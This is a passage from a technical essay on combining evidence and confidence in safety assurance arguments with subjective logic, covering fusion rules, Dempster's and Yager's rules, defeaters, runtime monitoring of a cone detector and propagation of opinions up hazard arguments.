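- *b* = (*b*₁·*u*₂ + *b*₂·*u*₁) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁·*u*₂)
- *d* = (*d*₁·*u*₂ + *d*₂·*u*₁) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁·*u*₂)
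- *u* = *u*₁·*u*₂ / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁·*u*₂)

The result is (0.833, 0.056, 0.111), the same triple that 15 passes and one failure would give. Dividing the fused belief by the fused uncertainty cancels the denominators and leaves *b*₁/*u*₁ + *b*₂/*u*₂. Since *W*·*b*/*u* is the number of favourable observations behind an opinion, cumulative fusion adds the two teams' passes, and it adds their failures in the same way.

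An assessor can fuse a late test result without redoing anything, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The formula also leaves out the base rate and *W*, so the prior counts only once however many opinions the assessor fuses.

A source with more evidence has more influence on the fused triple. In the example by Duan and colleagues, the formal verification has the triple (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), equivalent to 18 observations, and the test results have (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), equivalent to about five. The fused triple is (0.70, 0.22, 0.08), which is close to the verification's.

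### Sources that share data

Cumulative fusion counts evidence more than once when sources depend on the same observations. Suppose 18 tests passed, and ten analysts each read the report and form the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1). Cumulative fusion treats their opinions as 180 passed tests and lowers the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.011, although all ten opinions are based on the same 18 tests.

Jøsang illustrates the difference with two sensors that watch the same process. If they watch at different times, their observations add up. If they watch at the same time, Jøsang recommends averaging fusion, which averages the counts:

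- *b* = (*b*₁·*u*₂ + *b*₂·*u*₁) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂)
- *u* = 2·*u*₁·*u*₂ / (*u*₁ + *u*₂)

The formula for *d* has the same form as the one for *b*. Averaging the ten analysts' opinions gives (0.9, 0, 0.1) again, as it should. The assessor has to average all the opinions at once, because averaging them in stages can change the result. If three opinions rest on 6, 12 and 18 observations, their average is 12, but averaging the first two and then averaging that result with the third gives 13.5.

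Averaging also raises the group's uncertainty when one member knows nothing. If one analyst has read the report and another hasn't, their triples are (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1), and averaging their counts gives (0.82, 0, 0.18). Subjective logic's weighted fusion avoids this by weighting each opinion by its confidence, 1 − *u*, when it averages the counts. The analyst who hasn't read the report gets a weight of zero, so the result is (0.9, 0, 0.1).

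In practice, sources often overlap only partly. If two teams each tested a detector on 100 images and shared 60 of them, together they have evidence from 140 images. An assessor with the raw records can count each image once, which is better than choosing a formula for combining the two results.

Shared assumptions are harder to spot than shared images. The scanner's testers and the people who verified its software may have worked from the same specification, and if it is wrong, both may approve faulty software. In the NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) mention that the developers of one method admit that safety arguments often violate its assumption of independence.

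If any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of fifty reviews is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. This applies whether the reviewers are people or copies of one language model.

The assessor should therefore apply a doubt that affects every source after fusing the sources. Suppose ten sources each have the triple (0.9, 0, 0.1), and the assessor's belief that their common specification is correct is 0.9. Discounting each source by 0.9 and then fusing gives an uncertainty of 0.02, because the calculation treats the doubt as ten separate doubts that are unlikely to all be justified. Fusing first and then discounting gives 0.11. The uncertainty then can't fall below 0.1 however many sources the assessor adds, which is right because none of them tests the specification.

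### Witnesses who contradict each other

Lohn returns to the jury considering Mrs Peacock, the 80% reliable witness who accuses Colonel Mustard. Now Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. Only one of the two men can be the killer, so the witnesses can't both be reliable. If their reliability is otherwise independent, there are four cases:

| Mrs Peacock | Miss Scarlett | Probability | What follows |
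|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.60 | Impossible |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.15 | Plum did it |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.05 | Nothing |

The 0.60 is the conflict between the two sources. Dempster's rule, the original method of combination in Dempster–Shafer theory, removes this impossible case and scales up the others to sum to one. Dividing each by 0.4 gives a belief of 0.5 that Mustard did it and 0.375 that Plum did, with 0.125 left as uncertainty. In effect, the jury has learned that at least one witness is unreliable, and its trust in Mrs Peacock has dropped from 80% to 50%.

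Yager's rule moves the conflict into uncertainty instead. Belief is then 0.20 for Mustard and 0.15 for Plum, and the uncertainty is 0.65. This result is more cautious and suits a jury that suspects its initial reliability figures were wrong.

Dempster's rule works well for the witnesses, but it can fail badly with other inputs. In the best-known example, from Lotfi Zadeh, two doctors examine a patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99, the other gives concussion 0.99, and both give a brain tumour 0.01. Each doctor gives zero to the other's preferred diagnosis, so when the rule multiplies their probabilities, only the tumour has a nonzero product. After rescaling, the tumour has a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

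The same thing could happen with the scanner. Suppose one team is 99% sure that the software is faulty, another is 99% sure that the interlock is faulty, and each gives the remaining 1% to "no fault". Dempster's rule then gives "no fault" a belief of 1. If the teams had assessed only whether the scanner was faulty, not where, both triples for "no fault" would have been (0.01, 0.99, 0), and the rule would have given it a belief of 0.0001.

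A defender of the rule can reply that the problem lies in the inputs. Each team claimed to be certain that the other's fault didn't exist, and if both were right, "no fault" is the only possibility left. This reply is fair, and the assessor can address the problem by discounting the teams' opinions before combining them. If the assessor trusts each team only 95%, the belief in "no fault" drops from 1 to 0.01, and each suspected fault gets 0.48. An assessor who uses Dempster's rule should therefore never enter a zero that the source wouldn't defend.

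Jøsang thinks Dempster's rule is the wrong way to combine evidence and is better suited to combining preferences. If two friends want to eat together and each refuses the other's favourite restaurant, it makes sense to choose a third that both barely tolerate. But when two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, their disagreement is not a good reason to accept a third one that both consider unlikely.

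### New evidence, or another reading of the old

Lohn distinguishes two reasons for combining experts' opinions. One is to pool evidence from experts who have studied different material, since each adds something new. The other is simply to summarise the views of experts who disagree about the same articles, which adds no evidence.

In Lohn's example, two experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If we treat these figures as belief and the remainder as uncertainty, the (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) triples are (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). Dempster's and Yager's rules both combine them into (0.32, 0, 0.68). The combined belief is higher than either expert's because the experts have separate reasons to expect a catastrophe and no reasons not to expect one.

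If the experts have no uncertainty, their triples are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0), and Dempster's rule lowers the belief to 0.042. Yager's rule gives (0.03, 0.68, 0.29). Lohn notes that 0.042 matches the result from Bayes' theorem, but this is true only if both experts started from 50%. In that case, each expert has found evidence against a catastrophe, so combining their evidence lowers the probability further. If both had started from 1% and independently found evidence that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of about 81%. Dempster's rule gives 0.042 in both cases because it doesn't use a base rate.

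Cumulative fusion gives a different answer, 17.5%, if the analyst weights the experts equally. It treats their figures as estimates of a rate, such as the share of cones that a detector misses, and the best combined estimate of a rate lies between the two figures. For a single event, a combined figure outside the experts' range can be correct, so the analyst has to know which kind of claim the figures are about.

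Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who share their evidence. With two experts, the analyst multiplies their beliefs and takes the square root, does the same for disbelief and uncertainty, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the analyst considers each expert 30% reliable, their triples become (0.045, 0.255, 0.7) and (0.06, 0.24, 0.7). The table shows the results of combining these triples under different rules.

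| Rule | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | New evidence | (0.078, 0.419, 0.503) |
| Yager | New evidence | (0.076, 0.408, 0.516) |
| Cumulative fusion | New evidence | (0.081, 0.381, 0.538) |
| Logarithmic pooling | Same evidence | (0.052, 0.248, 0.700) |
| Averaging fusion | Same evidence | (0.053, 0.248, 0.700) |

The choice between adding evidence and pooling views matters much more here than the choice of formula. The three rules for new evidence reduce the uncertainty from 0.7 to about 0.5, while the two pooling rules leave it unchanged. Lohn's experts disagree only mildly, but logarithmic pooling can work poorly when experts disagree more strongly, because a zero from one expert makes the pooled value zero, whatever value the other gives. Pooling (0.9, 0, 0.1) with (0, 0.9, 0.1) gives (0, 0, 1), as if neither expert had seen any evidence.

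Lohn also says that logarithmic pooling has "external Bayesianity", and that this means the order of combining experts doesn't matter. Statisticians normally use the term to mean that if all the experts later receive the same new evidence, updating the pooled opinion gives the same result as updating each expert's opinion and then pooling.

### A proof and a failed test

Graydon and Holloway altered the scanner example to see how cumulative fusion handles a contradiction. In their version, engineers have proved that the source code meets its specification, and the proof gets the triple (0.95, 0, 0.05). Then a test of the software fails, and the failure gets (0, 0.95, 0.05). The fused triple is about (0.49, 0.49, 0.03).

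They then add a code inspection that found nothing wrong. It is weak evidence, with the triple (0.6, 0, 0.4), but it changes the combined result to (0.51, 0.47, 0.02), so belief is now higher than disbelief. With *W* = 2, the proof counts as 38 favourable observations, the failed test as 38 unfavourable ones and the inspection as three favourable ones. The inspection therefore changes the totals from 38 each to 41 favourable and 38 unfavourable.

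The proof and the test each had an uncertainty of 0.05. Combining them halved it, which is misleading because a reader who learns that they contradict each other should feel less sure about the software. Conflict, which Jøsang and colleagues call dissonance, doesn't raise *u*, so a fused triple with a low *u* and similar values for *b* and *d* may come from sources that can't all be right.

Such a triple can also arise without conflict. A fair coin that has landed heads 38 times and tails 38 times gives the same one, and there is nothing to investigate. But the claim that the software operates as intended is false if the failed test was valid, however many proofs and inspections support it. If the test was invalid, its result isn't evidence about the software.

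An investigation can find out which is the case. Graydon and Holloway suggest that an engineer might have set a compiler option incorrectly, making the program in the scanner behave differently from the source code. The proof and the inspection covered the source code, so neither could have revealed this mistake, and nor would another inspection. The test could have, because it was run on the actual program. In that case the assessor should disregard the proof and the inspection for this version, and the triple becomes (0, 0.95, 0.05). If instead the testers had misread a requirement, the assessor should disregard the test, and fusing the proof with the inspection gives (0.95, 0, 0.05) to two decimal places. The fused opinion of about one half doesn't fit either finding.

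Engineers may still decide to leave a real flaw alone, because fixing it could introduce a worse one. Graydon and Holloway accept this but insist that somebody should find the cause first. They worry that a team might use a calculated confidence figure to justify skipping the investigation.

Other fusion rules don't solve the problem. The table applies four of them to the same evidence.

| Rule | Proof and failed test | With the code inspection |
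|---|---|---|
| Cumulative fusion | (0.49, 0.49, 0.03) | (0.51, 0.47, 0.02) |
| Averaging fusion | (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) | (0.48, 0.45, 0.07) |
| Dempster | (0.49, 0.49, 0.03) | (0.71, 0.28, 0.01) |
| Yager | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | (0.05, 0.02, 0.93) |

Dempster's rule gives the weak inspection far more influence, raising belief from 0.49 to 0.71. The high uncertainty under Yager's rule is at least a warning, but it looks like missing evidence, so a manager may order more tests instead of asking why this one failed. The analyst also has to apply Yager's rule to all three sources at once. Combining the proof with the failed test first and then adding the inspection gives (0.59, 0.02, 0.39), which retains almost no disbelief from the failed test.

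Fusion can also hide contradictions in ordinary cases. In the original scanner case, the fault tree analysis of the interlock has the triple (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), so it counts against the claim that the interlock operates correctly. The interlock's tests have (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and the fused triple is (0.81, 0.15, 0.04). A reader who sees only the fused triple wouldn't guess that one of the sources was unfavourable. Assessors should therefore report the separate triples next to the fused one, and should not fuse sources while a contradiction between them is unexplained.

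### Doubts that lower confidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) divides defeaters, which are specific doubts about a claim, into two kinds. Rebutting defeaters are reasons to believe the claim is false, and undercutting defeaters are reasons to doubt the support for it. The triple can show this difference, because a rebutting defeater should turn belief into disbelief and an undercutting one should turn it into uncertainty.

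Suppose the triple for the scanner's software is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and somebody suggests that the testers used an old version. This undercuts the evidence, so trust discounting is suitable. If the assessor thinks the suggestion has a 50% chance of being right, the triple becomes (0.4, 0.05, 0.55).

Now suppose an airport reports that the scanner's software gave a passenger too much radiation, and the assessor again thinks there is an even chance that the report is right. This rebuts the claim. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, introduced operators for such cases, including a "refuting challenger". Herd and Heinemann describe it as moving belief to disbelief in proportion to the belief in the challenge, while leaving uncertainty unchanged. If *c* is the belief in the challenge, the simplest formula that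 fits this description is

- *b*′ = *b*·(1 − *c*)
- *d*′ = *d* + *b*·*c*
- *u*′ = *u*

With *c* = 0.5, the triple becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Belief is the same as after the doubt about the old version, but the manager should respond to that doubt by repeating the tests and to the airport report by finding out what happened to the passenger.

Cumulative fusion would have reduced belief much less. It would treat the report as an ordinary opinion, (0, 0.5, 0.5), equivalent to two unfavourable observations, giving a result of (0.73, 0.18, 0.09). The challenger removes half of the belief regardless of how much evidence supports it.

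An agent that distrusts a source must also decide where to move the source's belief. In one of Jøsang's examples, an agent has the triple (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for a source's trustworthiness, and the source's own triple for some claim is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the agent thinks an untrustworthy source is merely ignorant, discounting gives (0.08, 0.01, 0.91). Jøsang also defines an operator for a source that reports the opposite of what it believes, which gives (0.16, 0.65, 0.19). He advises using it only when the situation makes such behaviour plausible. If a supplier is careless but not lying, its report shouldn't count as evidence for the opposite of what it says.

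Such operators are fairly new. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) lists the inability to account for defeaters as a weakness of quantitative methods. *Certus* (2025), which presents a language for writing confidence calculations, treats a defeater as a negative premise that lowers confidence in the claim above it. Its software checks the analyst's formulas against twelve rules for handling defeaters before calculating confidence.

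A numerical penalty shouldn't replace settling the doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats a safety case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls for a written reason for each dismissal so that reviewers can check it, and warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

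Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, replace the numbers with three values, true, false and uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong or the assessor can safely treat it as an assumption. Their example is the claim that a program finds cracks in photographs of a structure as well as experts do when they inspect it up close. The program matches the experts on test photographs, but the experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs. The claim stays uncertain until somebody settles that doubt, and testing the program on more photographs wouldn't help.

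This method would also have stopped the code inspection from outweighing the failed test, because it requires strong evidence to point consistently in one direction. But every unresolved doubt has the same effect, so a team can't use the method to decide which one to investigate first. Hafver and colleagues also say that they haven't yet tried it on real cases. An assessor could combine the two approaches by using triples to rank the doubts and withholding approval until someone has dealt with the serious ones.

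### Updating a claim while the system runs

Evidence from operation keeps arriving after the engineers have finished the assurance case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, links claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a limit. If a measurement crosses its limit, the claim is in doubt. Accident rates are a "lagging" indicator, while "leading" indicators can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

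Herd and Heinemann built a rule for leading indicators and tried it on their cone detector. They wanted confidence to grow slowly while nothing goes wrong and to drop immediately after a violation. The rule works as follows:

1. A monitor checks ten video frames. A frame is a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones.
2. The count formulas turn the window of ten frames into a triple. With eight good frames and two violations, it is (8/12, 2/12, 2/12).
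3. Cumulative fusion adds this triple to the current opinion about the claim.
4. The refuting challenger then moves part of the claim's belief to disbelief. The part is equal to the window's disbelief, which is 2/12 here and zero if there were no violations.
5. The process starts again with the next ten frames, which don't overlap with the previous ones.

The table follows an illustrative claim that starts at (0.8, 0, 0.2), using the simple formula for the challenger. The last column shows cumulative fusion alone, which is equivalent to an ordinary Bayesian update.

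| Window | Herd and Heinemann's rule | Fusion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ten good frames | (0.90, 0, 0.10) | (0.90, 0, 0.10) |
| Eight good, two violations | (0.72, 0.21, 0.07) | (0.87, 0.07, 0.07) |
| Ten good frames | (0.79, 0.16, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) |

After the violations, fusion alone needs one good window to bring belief back to 0.90. The rule with the penalty needs six.

The researchers ran the detector in a driving simulator with roadworks. In one scene it got several cones wrong, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered, but ended lower than it started, while uncertainty fell throughout. In another scenario, violations accumulated and uncertainty turned mostly into disbelief. In a stretch without violations, belief rose. A short night-time scenario left some uncertainty because it had too few frames.

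These results show that the rule does roughly what its designers intended. They don't show that the final belief is a good guide to how the detector will perform, because the researchers didn't compare the two. The monitor also needs the cones' true positions, which a simulator supplies, but on a real road another sensor would have to.

The monitor's good frames are less informative than they look. A frame with no cones in range counts as a success, so driving along an empty road raises confidence in the detector. Confidence also rises if the detector misses 40% of the cones in every frame, because it never reaches the limit of one half. Yet the opinion that the windows update comes from a test in which the detector missed only about 4% of its cones. Fusion requires opinions about the same claim, but "finds this cone" is a much more demanding claim than "finds more than half of the cones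 in this frame".

Successive frames also show nearly the same scene, but Herd and Heinemann assume that the windows are independent. Uncertainty in their graphs therefore falls partly because repeated observations of the same cones count as independent evidence. They plan to relax the independence assumption.

### Responding quickly without losing coherence

The design-time data illustrate the case for a penalty. If the detector misses one of the next ten cones after its test on 2,440, an ordinary Bayesian update lowers the projected probability of finding a cone from 0.9562 to 0.9560, too small a drop for a safety manager watching that number to notice. If the penalty rule treats the ten cones as ten frames, belief falls from 0.956 to 0.876.

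Belief recovers slowly from the penalty when there is a lot of earlier evidence. The detector would need 364 good windows to bring belief back to 0.95. Belief recovered faster in the simulation, probably because the researchers had added uncertainty to the opinion at the start, which makes the earlier evidence count for less.

Over a longer period, this imbalance leads to absurd results. Suppose a detector has a constant rate of one violation per thousand frames. With the simple formula for the challenger, each violation removes one twelfth of the belief, no matter how much evidence has accumulated, while each good window adds less and less. Belief falls below one half after about 17,000 frames and to about 0.01 after a million, although 99.9% of the frames were good. Short simulations wouldn't show this. Letting old evidence expire would prevent it, and Herd and Heinemann suggest discounting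 with time, though for indicators that haven't received fresh data.

The penalty also makes the result depend on how the monitor groups the frames. In the table above, belief fell from 0.8 to 0.72 after 20 frames with two violations in the second half. With the violations in the first half, belief would have ended at 0.78, and with a single window of 20 frames it would have been 0.79. Fusion without the penalty gives 0.87 in all three cases. Giving recent failures more weight is reasonable, but the same evidence shouldn't produce a different belief just because the window length changed.

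The rule also doesn't guarantee that a violation lowers confidence. If the claim starts at (0.5, 0, 0.5), a window with nine good frames and one violation raises belief to 0.72, because the nine good frames outweigh the penalty. Herd and Heinemann say that any violation should have an immediate negative effect, but the rule doesn't meet this requirement when a claim has little evidence behind it.

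Bayesian updating can change a probability substantially after a single failure. The projected probability barely moved because it concerns only the next cone. A claim about the failure rate can respond much more, such as the claim that a system fails on fewer than one in a thousand trials. After 5,000 trials without failure, a flat starting curve gives this claim a probability of 0.993. One failure on the next trial lowers it to 0.960, so the probability that the claim is false rises from 0.7% to 4%, an almost sixfold increase.

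An analyst can also drop the ordinary update's assumption that the failure rate never changes. Suppose a detector normally fails on 0.1% of frames, but there is a 1% chance that conditions have changed, perhaps because of a new type of cone, and that it now fails on 30%. After a single failed frame, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of a change from 1% to 75%. Ten good frames in a row then lower it to about 8%. This method is at least as responsive as the penalty rule, recovers much faster from a chance failure, and doesn't depend on how the frames are grouped.

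Someone has to supply the 1% and the 30%, and for a new system these would be guesses. The window length and penalty size in the penalty rule are guesses too, but they are harder to recognise as statements about the world. The rule's strength is its simplicity, since a monitor can apply it with a few multiplications and an engineer can trace every drop in belief to particular frames.

For most systems, it would be safer to use the penalty only as an alarm that prompts someone to check the frames. The claim's recorded opinion would leave the penalty out and use ordinary fusion, or a model in which the failure rate can change. Herd and Heinemann propose a similar separation between leading and lagging indicators. They would use leading indicators to challenge a claim immediately and add lagging ones, such as incident rates, by cumulative fusion at scheduled reviews. They would also attach the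 two kinds to separate subclaims so that one incident doesn't count twice.

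## Carrying the numbers up an argument to the main claim

Fusion works only for opinions about the same claim. The main claim of an assurance case usually depends on several different claims, so an assessor needs other rules to combine the opinions about them. The X-ray scanner is safe only if its software and its interlock both work, but if it had two independent shut-off devices, either one alone could stop the beam. The assessor has to choose the rule that fits the argument, because the wrong one can hide a known fault or make a well-supported system look unsafe.

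### Three rules for combining claims

Suppose an assessor holds the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5) about the scanner's software and the same opinion about its interlock, based on independent evidence. If both claims must be true, subjective logic multiplies the opinions:

- *b* = *b*₁·*b*₂ + [(1 − *a*₁)·*a*₂·*b*₁·*u*₂ + *a*₁·(1 − *a*₂)·*u*₁·*b*₂] / (1 − *a*₁·*a*₂)
- *d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ − *d*₁·*d*₂
- *u* = 1 − *b* − *d*
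- *a* = *a*₁·*a*₂

The result is about (0.693, 0.19, 0.117, 0.25). Disbelief nearly doubles because the main claim is false if either subclaim is false. The projected probability is 0.7225, which is also what you get by multiplying the projected probabilities of the two subclaims (0.85 × 0.85). Compared with that multiplication, the rule adds only the breakdown into belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

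The breakdown can still be useful. In each row of this table, both subclaims have a projected probability of 0.85 and the main claim has 0.7225.

| Each subclaim | Main claim |
|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.15, 0) | (0.72, 0.28, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.69, 0.19, 0.12) |
| (0.7, 0, 0.3) | (0.63, 0, 0.37) |

Further tests of the scanner could help a lot in the last row, where disbelief is zero and uncertainty is more than a third, but they would change little in the first row.

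The long fraction in the formula for belief makes belief in the main claim depend on the base rates as well as the evidence. Multiplying the beliefs in the two subclaims gives 0.64. A further 0.16 covers the cases where the evidence supports one subclaim and leaves the other open. In those cases the main claim is true if the open subclaim is true, and the the open subclaim's base rate puts that chance at a half. If all of the 0.16 stayed as uncertainty, the main claim's own base rate would put the chance at only a quarter. The rule corrects for this by moving a third of the 0.16 into belief. With base rates of 0.9 for the subclaims, belief in the main claim would be 0.72, and with 0.1 it would be 0.65, although the evidence is the same in both cases.

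If any one subclaim is enough, the rule is a mirror image of multiplication:

- *b* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ − *b*₁·*b*₂
- *d* = *d*₁·*d*₂ + [*a*₁·(1 − *a*₂)·*d*₁·*u*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)·*a*₂·*u*₁·*d*₂] / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − *a*₁·*a*₂)
- *u* = 1 − *b* − *d*
- *a* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ − *a*₁·*a*₂

For two shut-off devices that each have the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5), this gives (0.96, 0.017, 0.023, 0.75). The projected probability is again the ordinary answer, 0.9775, which is one minus the 0.15 × 0.15 chance that both devices fail.

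The third rule, deduction, covers a step from a premise to a conclusion. The assessor supplies an opinion about the premise and two conditional opinions about the conclusion, one for the case where the premise is true and one for the case where it is false. The projected probability follows the law of total probability:

P(conclusion) = P(premise) · P(conclusion if premise true) + P(not premise) · P(conclusion if premise false)

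The rule calculates the conclusion's triple as a weighted average of three others. The first is the triple the conclusion would have if the premise were true, weighted by the belief in the premise. The second is the triple it would have if the premise were false, weighted by the disbelief. The third is the triple it would have if nobody knew anything about the premise, weighted by the uncertainty, and it depends on base rates.

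*A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) applies deduction to software that recognises construction signs. The premise is that the car's camera is working properly in the specified weather, which they judge "very likely true with high confidence" and write as (0.874, 0.051, 0.075). If the premise is true, a test in which the software found 500 of 510 signs gives (0.977, 0.020, 0.004). If it is false, the system should notice and switch itself off, but they assume no evidence about that yet, so the opinion for that case is vacuous. Deduction combines these three opinions into (0.89, 0.018, 0.092) for the main claim.

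The belief of 0.89 is higher than the belief in the premise. Evidence about the camera and the software accounts for 0.874 × 0.977, or 0.854. The other 0.036 comes from the uncertainty about the camera, which the rule treats as half true because the base rate is 0.5. The paper also lists an expected value of 0.98 for the main claim. The triple gives 0.94 with a base rate of 0.5, and would need a base rate of about 0.98 to give the published figure. Checking such a calculation therefore requires the base rate of every conclusion as well as those of the inputs.

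### An opinion for every step

In their 2026 scheme, Herd and colleagues apply deduction to every arrow in an argument, so each arrow needs its own pair of conditional opinions. Where several claims meet, the assessor combines them before applying deduction. The assessor uses multiplication if all the claims must hold, the rule for alternatives if any one is enough, and fusion if they are separate lines of support for one claim.

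The main claim in their example needs two subclaims. One subclaim, that the developers have mitigated a particular hazard, has two lines of support, but nobody has developed the second. The other subclaim holds if either of two protective measures works. For every step, they set the opinion to (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the premise is true and (0, 1, 0) if it is false. In effect, each step keeps 95% of the belief that reaches it and turns the other 5% into uncertainty.

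They tried three sets of inputs. Vacuous evidence left the main claim vacuous, and the table shows the other two. In the "partial confidence" scenario, the three pieces of evidence have the triples (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Claim | Full confidence in the evidence | Partial confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First line of support for the hazard claim | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
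| Hazard mitigated | (0.91, 0, 0.09) | (0.82, 0, 0.18) |
| First measure works | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) |
| Second measure works | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) |
| At least one measure is enough | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) |
| Main claim | (0.86, 0, 0.14) | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

Even with perfect evidence, the main claim has an uncertainty of 0.14, all of it from the reasoning. Counting this uncertainty is an advantage over methods that assume a conclusion follows once its premises hold, but it also lowers belief in the main claim as steps are added. Ten steps in a row at 0.95 each would reduce a belief of 1 to 0.60, so an author who breaks one large step into several small ones needs to justify a value above 0.95 for each small step.

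Using (0, 1, 0) for a false premise is severe. The evidence for the second protective measure has a disbelief of 0.3, and the step turns all of it into disbelief that the measure works. That is right if the 0.3 reflects a failed test, but if it reflects the chance that the testers ran the test badly, the measure could still work. With a vacuous opinion in place of (0, 1, 0), and a base rate of 0.5, the claim's triple would be about (0.62, 0, 0.38). An assessor therefore needs to know why the premise might be false to choose these opinions sensibly.

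The assessor can treat assumptions similarly, either leaving the main claim conditional ("safe, if the road is dry") or using deduction to include the assumption in the result. After deduction, the assessor marks the assumption as used so that nobody applies it again higher in the argument. Suppose that the main claim in the partial-confidence scenario is certainly false when its assumption fails, and that the assumption has the triple (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Deduction then lowers belief in the main claim from 0.74 to about 0.45 and raises disbelief from 0.05 to about a third.

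The paper's test of its assumption contains a slip. It labels one case "full uncertainty" but gives it the triple (0, 1, 0), which represents total disbelief.

The scheme takes a lot of work, since even this small argument of six steps needs twelve conditional opinions, two for each step, besides those for the assumption. The researchers avoided this work by using the same pair for every step, but in a real case each pair would need its own justification. They also acknowledge that multiplication and the rule for alternatives, like cumulative fusion, assume independent evidence, which real arguments often lack.

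### One refuted hazard among twenty-one

Many safety arguments claim that the developers have dealt with every hazard on a list. In 2013, Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues proposed assessing such arguments with three numbers, "sufficiency" (belief), "insufficiency" (disbelief) and uncertainty. They combined the numbers for different hazards by taking a weighted average, and in their example all the weights were equal.

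Graydon and Holloway extended that example to 21 hazards. Formal verification supports the claims that twenty of them have been eliminated, each with the triple (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and other evidence supports the claim that the last is controlled. They then supposed that somebody had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one of the twenty, so the proof didn't establish what it was meant to. That hazard's triple became (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). In another version, all the proofs were sound, but according to operating records the last hazard occurred far more often than its limit allowed.

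| Version | Triple for the main claim |
|---|---|
| All 21 hazards well supported | (0.801, 0.101, 0.099) |
| One proof invalid | (0.765, 0.139, 0.096) |
| Operating records contradict one claim | (0.777, 0.127, 0.096) |

The sufficiency barely changes, because one hazard out of 21 has less than a twentieth of the weight. Ayoub's paper doesn't give a formal test for accepting an argument, but it rejects one version because uncertainty is high relative to belief. All three of these arguments pass by that standard, even though two of them include strong evidence against the main claim that the developers have dealt with all the hazards.

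Graydon and Holloway also changed how the analyst divides the hazards. In the version with the invalid proof, they redefined nineteen of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, leaving three in total. The system and the evidence stayed the same, but they report that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure looks like an arithmetic error, because the average of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815 is 0.555, and dividing their sum by 21 instead of 3 gives 0.079. The corrected triple is about (0.555, 0.370, 0.075).

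A weaker form of the objection still holds, since regrouping the hazards shouldn't lower the figure by 0.21 either. Graydon and Holloway conclude that the regrouped argument would be rejected. But with the corrected numbers, it would probably be accepted because its uncertainty is very low, so the masking is worse than they thought. The sensitivity to grouping is easier to fix, because giving the merged hazard nineteen times the weight of each of the others returns the average to 0.765. Graydon and Holloway point out that the original paper gives no advice on choosing weights.

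Better weights wouldn't fix the masking, because an average estimates the share of hazards the developers have dealt with, and the main claim is about every hazard. Multiplication suits such a claim, but with these inputs it gives a pessimistic result even when nothing has gone wrong. Twenty-one independent subclaims with projected probabilities of about 0.85 multiply to 0.03, and disbelief in the main claim is 0.89. The invalid proof raises the disbelief to 0.99, but a manager who had already rejected the system at 0.89 would learn nothing from the change.

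### Small doubts that multiply

Cyra and Górski's method multiplies the beliefs in the subclaims when all of them must hold. Graydon and Holloway tested it with twenty hazards, using the method's verbal scale. The assessor was sure that the developers had adequately mitigated four of them, had "very high confidence" about thirteen and "high confidence" about three. The method's software rated the system acceptable "with very low confidence". When the assessor was still sure about four hazards but had "very high confidence" about only one and "high confidence" about fifteen, the software reported no confidence.

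In two further tests, the assessor was certain that nineteen of the twenty hazards were under control. When there was almost no support for the claim that the last one was, the result was again "very low confidence". When there was good evidence that it was not, the result was again a complete lack of confidence. A reader who saw only the final verdict couldn't tell whether there were many slight doubts about the system or a single serious problem.

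The low figures may not be mistakes. If an assessor is 95% confident about each of twenty hazards and the doubts are independent, the chance that all twenty are under control is 0.95^20, or 0.36, and on average one hazard is not under control. An assessor who finds 0.36 absurdly low may be more than 95% confident about each hazard, or may think that the doubts have a common cause. If the doubts all come from distrust of the same verification tool, they are justified or unjustified together, and the chance that all twenty hazards are under control is 0.95.

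However the doubts are related, the chance that at least one subclaim is false can't exceed their sum, so confidence in the main claim is at least one minus that sum. Here the sum is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which gives a lower limit of zero. The twenty judgements are therefore compatible with any confidence in the main claim from 0 to 0.95.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both calculations to part of an argument about cyberattacks. The claim is that a company can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it:

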